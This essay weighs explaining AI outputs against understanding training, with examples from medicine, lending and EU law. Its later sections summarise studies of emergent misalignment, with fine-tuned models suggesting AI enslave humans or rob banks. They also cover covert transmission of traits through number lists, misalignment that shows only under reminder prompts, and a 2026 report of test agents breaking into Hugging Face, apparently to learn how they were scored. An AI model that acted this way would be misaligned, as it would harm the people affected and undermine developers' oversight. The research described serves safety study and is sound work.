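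In a 2017 speech at a leading machine-learning conference, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said that the field had become alchemy. He said engineers were using tricks without knowing why they worked, and he wanted simple experiments and theorems that would explain them. He was criticizing the lack of a theory of training rather than the lack of explanations for single outputs.

Most researchers don't name unexplained outputs as their main worry, and some of those who worry about understanding deep learning are thinking of theory rather than outputs. The case for explaining outputs therefore has to rest on the arguments for it, not on how many researchers share the worry.

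### An average and a single patient

Suppose a network reads scans and gives the wrong answer for 2% of patients. A doctor can't tell from that error rate whether the network is wrong about the patient in front of her.

More detailed figures can help. If 900 of the 1,000 patients were scanned on an old machine, with 9 errors, and 100 on a new one, with 11 errors, the error rate is 1% for the old machine and 11% for the new one. The overall rate of 2% is then too low for a patient scanned on the new machine.

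An explanation of the output can be even more specific. If the network called the scan cancerous because of one bright patch, and the doctor knows the patch is a surgical scar, she has a reason to doubt this answer. A table of error rates is unlikely to list patients with that scar separately.

In principle, the hospital could measure the error rate separately for every kind of patient. But measuring an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 patients. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether the patient smokes, divide patients into 1,024 groups, so measuring the error rate this accurately in every group would take about 770,000 patients. An explanation can point to the characteristic worth testing.

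An explanation of an output can't remove all doubt about a single case. If a network gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, the doctor might know exactly how the network arrived at that number and still not know whether the patient will survive. The AI Impacts question similarly distinguished the true reasons for a decision from whether the decision was correct.

Many people think a good record is enough reason to trust a system's outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully knows why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex London used such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that in medicine, whether a system has proved accurate in tests should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*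 (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result if the process behind it is reliable, as shown by tests, a record of successful use and expert knowledge. But they add that a reliable result doesn't settle what the doctor ought to do.

Scientists constantly rely on work that they can't check. On one common view, this is reasonable only if they can trust a colleague who understands the work. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued that scientists can't meet this condition when they use opaque networks, because nobody understands everything that a network has learned in training. *Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The paper argues that biologists can rely on AlphaFold2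 without such a colleague, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly carried out convincing tests of its reliability for the job in hand.

AlphaFold2 suits this argument unusually well. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, so researchers can compare many predictions with the measured shapes. A biologist who doubts one prediction can often check it before anyone comes to harm. The shape is also useful even if nobody knows how the network predicted it.

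*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) imagines a network that reports that the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, is true but can't explain why. The book says this would not be much use to mathematicians. That is a little too strong, because if the network had never been wrong, they would know to try to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. But mathematicians mostly want the proof, and they would still have to find it.

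People need explanations more when they can't ignore the result, as with a refused loan or an operation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) mentions the view that explanations are unnecessary because Facebook makes millions of recommendations without users asking for reasons. But those users can ignore a recommended page they dislike.

### Right answers on the wrong grounds

Tests work best when they resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Using the system can change those conditions, as an incident with pneumonia patients shows.

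In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. According to Caruana and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. A neural network was more accurate than the rules, but the researchers did not use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing about asthma, or something equally dangerous that nobody had noticed.

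Ordinary tests would not have caught the mistake, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma will be right on both old and new records from the same hospitals. But if doctors use the prediction to send these patients home, perhaps 20% of them will die. Testing the model on more records like the old ones would only make it look better.

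The hospital could test the model's decisions as well as its predictions by letting it decide for half of the patients, chosen at random, and comparing the deaths in the two halves. This is a much better test, but it might still miss the problem. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the model would decide for 500. If a tenth of them had asthma, the model would cause 7 or 8 extra deaths among those 50, raising the total in its half from 47 or 48 to about 55. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. A doctor who read the rule about asthma would have seen the danger before the model sent anyone home.

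Explanations also help developers repair a model. Developers who find a bad rule in a readable model can delete it. But if they remove asthma from a network's data and retrain it, the network may use patients' prescriptions as a proxy for asthma. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, lists the difficulty of finding and correcting faults among the main drawbacks of opaque systems. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* recommends explanations for noticing failures that developers did not foresee.

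Explanations help only if somebody can recognise when the grounds for an output are wrong. The rule about asthma alarmed doctors because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a network relies on a pattern in a scan that no doctor has studied, doctors can't tell from an accurate description of the pattern whether it is a discovery or an accident of the data. They would have to investigate it, as they would any new medical claim.

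Anyone with enough results can discover some biases by counting, so *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) claims too much when it says that "it is through explanation that biases can be discovered". If a bank approves 60% of the applicants in one group and 40% in another, and both groups have the same record of repaying loans, the unequal treatment is plain without any explanation. An explanation becomes useful when the bank has to find the cause.

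### Contesting a decision

*Making AI Intelligible* says that we don't want to live in a world where people go to prison, or undergo invasive medical treatment, for reasons they can't understand. One practical argument for this is that a person can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on three facts. It adds 2 points for every 10,000 euros of yearly income and 1 point for every year at the current address, then subtracts 3 points for every missed payment. It lends to anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros, moved a year ago and has missed one payment gets 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 points, so the lender refuses her.

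If she knows how the score works, she can do several things:

- She can correct a mistake. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, her real score is 7.
- She can change her situation. After another year at the same address, her score will be 5.
- She can attack the rule itself, for example by arguing that moving house says nothing about whether she pays her debts.

Fleisher writes that opacity makes it harder for people to contest a decision, seek a remedy or get a better result next time. A loan applicant who is refused without reasons has no idea which of these to try, and knowing that the lender judges 98% of its applicants correctly doesn't help her.

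European law has begun to require explanations of this kind. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including many used in lending, hiring and policing. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must, if asked, clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

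The EU's Court of Justice went into more detail in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case under the older data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

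The ruling makes nearly the same distinction as the one between a trace and an explanation, but the Court did not ask for circuits or features. This is fortunate for companies that use large networks, because researchers who trace circuits still fail on most of the outputs they try. A lender can often find out what would have changed the model's output by altering an entry and running the model again, without understanding anything inside it.

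This method has limits. Some entries matter only in combination, and nobody can try every combination of 300 entries. Some changes produce impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The answer may also be true but incomplete. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, she still doesn't know whether the model uses the postcode as a stand-in for her ethnic group.

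As well as addressing the explanation of outputs, the AI Act sets standards for the data that developers use to train high-risk systems. An explanation given to one applicant wouldn't show whether the data met those standards.

### Whether people do any better

Some philosophers think that critics of AI apply a double standard, because human decisions are not very transparent either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by Zerilli and colleagues, makes this argument. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts and rules, not the activity of her neurons, and her explanation may leave out influences she doesn't know about. The paper concludes that we should ask machines for roughly the same kind of reasons, not for a deeper account than we would accept from a person.

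Søgaard illustrates the problem with a doctor called Mary. By an unlikely coincidence, every patient she has treated for sleep apnoea also had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, has breathing problems at night and bushy eyebrows. Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea, but Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and decides to complain. The health board can't easily determine whether his eyebrows influenced the diagnosis. Mary may sincerely deny it because she isn't aware of the influence, and psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their own judgements. She may also have forgotten the patients who gave her the habit.

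A network in Mary's place would be easier to investigate. The board could show it the same photograph with thinner eyebrows and see whether the diagnosis changed. It could repeat the test a thousand times, and the network would not remember the earlier attempts or try to look consistent. Its developers could also print every step of the calculation. Søgaard therefore thinks networks are, in practice, less opaque than people.

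His comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace networks with people for transparency, but a weaker one to someone who wants the network explained. If the test with the eyebrows takes little effort, there is less excuse for not doing it.

People are also subject to checks that don't depend on knowing how they think. Mary can lose her licence, and Eric can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere and probably doesn't share her habit. If 500 hospitals use the same network, a second opinion from another of them may just repeat the first. A judge's written reasons also let other people hold her to them. If she says she gave one defendant a shorter sentence because he had a clean record, the next defendant with a clean record can ask for the same treatment. A bank could meet a similar standard if it showed that the factor it named has a similar effect on other applicants.

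Since we don't expect a complete account of how people reach their decisions, we shouldn't demand one of the network, but we can still ask which factors were decisive, as we do with judges and doctors.

### Explanations that mislead

A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people act on it. If a lender wrongly tells an applicant that she was rejected because she moved recently, she may wait a year to reapply without improving her chances.

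A network's own account of its reasoning can be false, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it adds numbers. Many commercial tools instead build a second, simpler model that imitates the network, then present the simpler model's reasons as the network's. Fleisher's example is LIME, which fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained.

The nine-number network shows how this can be useful but also mislead. For inputs close to (1,1), its output is exactly 2 − x1 − x2, so a tool like LIME would give each input a weight of −1, meaning that it lowers the output. These weights correctly predict that switching off either input raises the output from 0 to 1. They wrongly predict that switching off both raises it to 2, when the network actually gives 0. Close to (0,0), the formula is x1 + x2, so each input raises the output there.

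Critics say that such tools produce rationalisations, because the simple model follows a different procedure from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. The person asking doesn't know whether theirs is one of those cases, so the explanation has the same weakness as the average it was supposed to improve on.

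Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from inaccurate models. Physics students, for example, calculate how a block slides down a slope while ignoring friction. Every real slope has friction, but the model still explains why a block slides faster down a steeper one. He thinks an explanation can provide real understanding even if it doesn't follow the network's procedure or match its output for every input. The formula 2 − x1 − x2 supports his view. It contains no hidden units, but it correctly shows whether switching off one input would have changed the output.

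But a physicist knows roughly when friction matters, while someone who uses LIME on a large network usually can't tell how far from the original input LIME's formula still holds. Fleisher's argument shows that an approximate explanation can be a real one, but tests are still needed to show whether a given explanation is good enough for the purpose.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) argues that after-the-fact explanations may give doctors a false sense that they understand a system, and that regulators should rely on careful clinical trials instead. The pneumonia example suggests that trials alone can miss a danger that a readable rule reveals, although the rule in that case was the model itself, not an after-the-fact explanation of it.

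Rudin proposes using readable models from the start. She describes one that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone with more than three previous offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. On data from one county in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. A readable model can still be unfair, but a 19-year-old man with no previous offences can see that this one predicts his arrest only because of his age and sex, and he can object.

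Fleisher agrees that simple models are preferable where they are equally accurate. Many developers believe that simple models are less accurate when the input is an image or text, and nobody has written a rule with three conditions that recognises a tumour.

### Where testing is enough

The need to explain outputs varies by use. Good tests are enough when people can check the answers and nobody is owed a reason, as with predictions of protein shapes. An explanation might still teach biologists something, but they can use the predictions safely without one.

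When a network diagnoses from scans, testing its accuracy should come before explaining its outputs, because an explanation can't make an inaccurate network accurate. Explanations may help doctors spot unusual patients, but hospitals can test this too. They could give some doctors only the network's answer and others the answer with an explanation, then see which group makes fewer mistakes. If the explanations make doctors more confident without reducing their mistakes, the hospital would do better without them.

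Demands for an explanation are hardest to refuse when a model helps decide loans, jobs or prison sentences. People have a right to challenge these decisions, and tests of reliability are weaker than they look. Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them fail to repay. The bank knows it was wrong about 5% of the people it accepted, but it can't calculate an error rate for the 300 it refused, because they never had the chance to repay. Similarly, a court that keeps someone in prison can't observe whether they would have committed a crime outside. These unmeasured errors are the ones that harm the people who complain, so good average accuracy doesn't adequately answer their complaints. A simple model is the safest choice here if it is accurate enough. A lender that insists on a neural network should at least be able to name the main factors in a decision and show that changing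 them changes the result.

General-purpose chatbots fit none of these cases well. They answer questions on every subject, so no set of tests covers their use, and a company can't study the explanations of millions of answers a day. Explaining an answer that somebody has complained about may lead to a fix, but it offers little protection against harmful answers that nobody has noticed or that the model hasn't given yet, which are the ones Amodei most wants to find.

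## The case that training is the greater worry

Some researchers think that the more serious gap in our understanding concerns training, which gives a model the tendencies behind all its later answers. Their argument has four premises:

1. People will give a deployed model inputs that nobody has checked.
2. Explaining an output that the model has already given does not change what it will do with other inputs.
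3. What it does with those inputs depends on its dispositions, meaning the tendencies to respond in certain ways that it acquired in training.
4. Nobody can yet derive those dispositions from the training data and the training procedure.

If all four are true, better explanations of outputs would leave the main danger in place.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 different 20-word messages, and people also paste whole documents into chatbots. Guarantees about average error on new examples don't help much, because they cover only examples from the same source as the training data.

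The second premise needs a qualification, because an explanation of one output can help developers predict and correct others that share its mechanism. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises.

### Programming a model through its data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) defend both in *You Are What You Eat*. They write about alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a person wants. Developers usually pursue this through fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a smaller, carefully selected set of examples. The examples may be answers written by people, or people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

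Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this an indirect form of programming. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines its behaviour, but developers directly control only the data. Two networks can do equally well on the training data and still behave differently on other inputs. For example, the small network that counts its inputs and the one that compares them behave differently when both inputs are 0.5. The paper compares AI developers to chemical engineers, who control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. Developers can use scaling laws to predict the loss, but unlike chemical engineers, they don't know the product's exact properties in advance.

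Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more alarming version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. The conditions in which the taste for sugar evolved gave little hint that people would do this.

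An analogy can't show how often training goes wrong in this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why it could, even if the data describe the desired behaviour perfectly. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Roughly speaking, with n training examples the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

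where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy wins in the end, but a simpler and less accurate solution can win while n is small.

Suppose the intended behaviour has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 100, because it includes many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that ignores most of them has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 10.

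| Training examples | Value for the shortcut | Value for the intended behaviour | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,608 | 6,082 | Shortcut |
| 200,000 | 22,122 | 21,221 | Intended behaviour |

The preference changes at about 104,000 examples. Below that number, the theory favours the shortcut although the data fit the intended behaviour better.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, which calculates how probable each solution is given the data, but developers train models with gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two seemed to agree. Small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex and more accurate one. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help as well as harm, and developers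 can't tell from the formula alone which to expect.

### Insecure code and violent advice

Experiments on fine-tuning give more direct evidence for the fourth premise. The best known is by Jan Betley and colleagues, who first described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

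That result was expected, but the fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code were surprising. It gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of these questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

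They also trained models on two comparison datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on security. Models trained on these datasets did not give broadly harmful answers in the original tests, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate purpose made the difference because it explains the flaws without any malice by the assistant.

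The effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on wrong answers about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a careless reader of the data might miss the more harmful examples.

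Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Their grader gave higher scores to bad answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers think the model already had some representation of being misaligned, which training only had to strengthen.

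Results vary considerably between models. According to Science Media Centre Spain, up to half of the answers were misaligned in some of the models that Betley and colleagues studied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and measured an increase of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, but it cites a team that found no effect from training Qwen3-32B on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four model families it tested less aligned, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

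This variation supports the fourth premise, because a developer who knew the dataset and the training code still couldn't have predicted how badly a particular model would turn out. Some prediction may be possible, though. Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) recorded its internal activity as it read the test questions. From this activity they could partly predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning.

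The experiments are also artificial. A company has little reason to fine-tune a model on thousands of flawed programs and nothing else. The usual test, which critics have called unrealistic, has only eight questions, and another AI model judges the answers. The experiments still show that training on a narrow task can change a model in ways people would not expect from a description of the task.

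### A preference hidden in numbers

A person who read the flawed programs carefully could at least notice that something was wrong with them. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, even a careful reader would find nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
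2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away any reply that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats. One reply began "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for cases in which the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, w, and two outputs, a number equal to 2w and a score for cats equal to 3w. The teacher and student both start with w = 1, so their outputs are 2 and 3. Training the teacher to give cats a score of 4.5 raises its w to 1.5, which also changes its number to 3.

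The student learns to copy that number. It can do so only by raising w to 1.5, which also raises its score for cats to 4.5, although cats played no part in its training. But if other parts of the student had started differently, its score for cats might have been −3w, and the same training would have lowered it. In a real network the link is much weaker because there are many weights, but Cloud and colleagues proved that under certain conditions imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction.

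Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. In their tests, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of these and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without one. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for one model to influence another.

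Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, but Tang and colleagues found that preferences could also pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though usually much more weakly. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every comparison model. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a typical gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

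Tang and colleagues also looked for what in the lists transmits the preference. They counted how often the teacher began its replies with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so that the new lists preserved only how common each number was. Students trained on them still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in one family of small models, and 5% to 36% in a second family.

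In another experiment, Tang and colleagues changed the documents from which the teacher learned its preference, moving the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning. The teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of its bias. Its answers about animals would not have revealed this difference. The researchers say developers have to examine a model's training data as well as the preferences it expresses to find out what it will pass on.

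*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way as the harmless fondness for cats. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the number lists as one case of "covert influence", in which neither a human reader nor an AI judge finds more than a slight trace of the trait in the data. AI companies often train models on other models' output, and they can't rule out such influence by reading the data. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile, which is some comfort, but developers can't rely on that fragility unless they know which conditions make the effect strong.

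### Explaining a result of training from the inside

The best explanation so far of emergent misalignment came from looking inside a trained model, which counts against the view that only a theory of training can help. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened each of these features in the original model to see whether it became misaligned.

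Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious. Several others concerned sarcasm, including one active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

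Wang and colleagues suggest the following explanation. A model that learns to predict text from the internet has to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours any change that makes the code more probable. Strengthening a villainous character is one such change, since a villain would happily give someone unsafe code. But this strengthens the character's other habits too, so the model becomes more likely to recommend robbing a bank.

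This account also fits the results from the dataset in which users asked for the insecure code. A helpful teacher would supply flawed examples for a lesson on security, so training on them would be less likely to strengthen the villain persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. As a control, they strengthened 50 features in each of three other models, chosen at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had increased most. These almost never caused coherent misaligned answers. The effect therefore depends on which feature they strengthen and doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

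Developers can also monitor persona features during training for early signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still gave no misaligned answers on the usual test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

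The third premise is weaker than it looks. Dispositions come from training, but they exist in the finished weights, and two identical networks have the same dispositions even if they were trained differently. In principle, researchers could find a dangerous disposition by studying the weights, without a theory of how training produced it. Someone who can't predict what a dataset will do to a model can still train the model, examine its weights, and then decide whether to release it.

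How much this helps depends on whether researchers know what to look for. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably brought it out, and could compare the model with a slightly earlier version. When they ranked features without using the test questions, the important ones were still in the top 100, but they didn't know whether they could have confirmed the features' role without those questions. A developer worried about an unknown disposition in a model after months of training has none of these advantages.

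### Repairs that hold for the test questions

Another reply is that developers can fix bad dispositions as they find them. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of examples of good health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%, and neither repair required a theory of training.

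Dubiński and colleagues tested repairs of this kind more severely. They asked the usual questions both as written and with an added detail that recalled the bad training data. In one experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

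For models that had learned from insecure code, the reminder was an instruction to write the answer in the form of a piece of Python code, or a remark that the request was for a class. The results were as follows:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
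| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The result in the last row corrects the earlier finding that training on insecure code does no wider harm if users ask for the code. The training did some wider harm in GPT-4.1 that the usual questions had not revealed. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

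A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, in the hope that the model won't carry it over to other situations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better when given no instruction. But some harmless instructions, such as one telling it to be "maximally truth-seeking", led it to give misaligned answers, which they didn't do with the original model.

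The second row of the table is fairly good news for people who favour repair, because further training removed nearly all the misaligned answers, even with the reminder. But the remaining 0.41% still means about 4,100 misaligned answers in a million such conversations. The first row is more worrying, because real training data are likely to contain some bad examples among many good ones, and the usual questions gave almost no sign of the problem.

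Testers can find such a disposition only if they think of the right reminder. Here the training data helped a lot, because anyone who knew about the fish recipes would think to ask about fishing. An explanation of the model's good answers to ordinary questions might never have led testers to fish. But a large model learns from trillions of words, and nobody could list and test every unusual combination of topic and tone in them.

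Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that such trial and error will not be enough to keep AI systems safe as they operate further from the conditions of their training. They accept that machine learning has so far advanced with essentially no theory of how internal structure relates to generalisation, but they compare this to the early history of the steam engine. Engineers built the first engines without a theory of heat. As people ran engines at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and thermodynamics became necessary for safety.

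The comparison is reasonable, but a theory of training might not supply what this argument needs. Simon and colleagues hope their learning mechanics will help developers design datasets and give AI safety research firmer foundations. But they expect it mainly to describe coarse averages and leave out much of the detail. Such a theory might not predict that poisoned fish recipes would affect a model's advice on a fishing trip. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. If so, developers would have to rely more on restrictions and monitoring after release.

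### Tracing an output back to its data

Researchers can also try to trace an output to the training examples that caused it. One way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s.

If a model's output is its weight w, and it is trained on four examples with targets of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average of half the squared error is lowest at w = 2. The slope of the loss on the last example at that point is 2 − 5 = −3. Dividing this slope by the curvature of the average loss (1) and by the number of examples (4) gives −0.75, the estimated change in w from removing the 5. The estimated new weight is therefore 1.25, while retraining on the other three examples would give exactly 1.

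The estimate is more accurate when each example has less influence. With 99 targets of 1 and a single 5, w would be 1.04, and the estimate of w without the 5 would be 1.0004, very close to the true value of 1. For a model with many weights, the same calculation estimates the change in every weight, and researchers can use those changes to estimate how any particular output would differ.

In a large network, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A model with ten billion weights would need 10^20 entries, so researchers have to approximate the table. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, which large training runs seldom do, and it doesn't account for the order of the examples. These problems help explain why Søgaard called attempts to trace outputs to training examples generally unreliable.

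Even exact influence scores would sometimes explain little. When a student model learns a preference for an animal from lists of numbers, much of the effect can come from how common each number is in the whole dataset. A ranking might show that one list contributed slightly more than another, but even the top-ranked list wouldn't mention the animal. Influence scores also start from an output that somebody has already chosen to examine. Developers could use them to find which examples to remove after a bad answer, but the scores wouldn't by themselves reveal a disposition that had not yet appeared.

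Vetter and colleagues started from features instead. They took 23 of the features that had caused misaligned answers and ranked a million web documents by how active each feature was when the model processed them. Documents about villains, domination and coercion came near the top, as did sarcastic and mocking writing on many subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the top-ranked documents were relevant to it.

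But the documents did not make the models clearly misaligned, even after the researchers had turned them into questions and answers. The researchers succeeded only when they used new questions and answers that another AI model had written based on the same documents. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the new text was based on randomly selected documents. The subject matter and the form of the text evidently both contributed, but Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or the AI model's style.

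This method also has important weaknesses. The companies behind the four models have not published their training data, so the researchers had to use a public collection that is probably similar. And a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, just as a new detective novel may remind a reader of Sherlock Holmes without having taught her anything about him. Vetter and colleagues say that adding or removing such documents before training a model would test this directly, but that they couldn't afford to do it.

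### A break-in and a pause

Events in 2026 give some idea of which gap worries developers more. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Meanwhile, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced a broader pause in September after another incident.

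OpenAI's September pause covered not only training but also evaluations and other uses of tools by its most capable models, so the company was not worried about training alone. Pausing training may reflect a fear of what it will produce, but it also prevents harmful actions that agents could take during training, whether or not anyone understands what the training would have produced. METR asked about behaviour that had already occurred, but the answer also matters for later training. If the agents attacked to learn about the scoring, developers have a reason to check whether earlier training rewarded that kind of behaviour.
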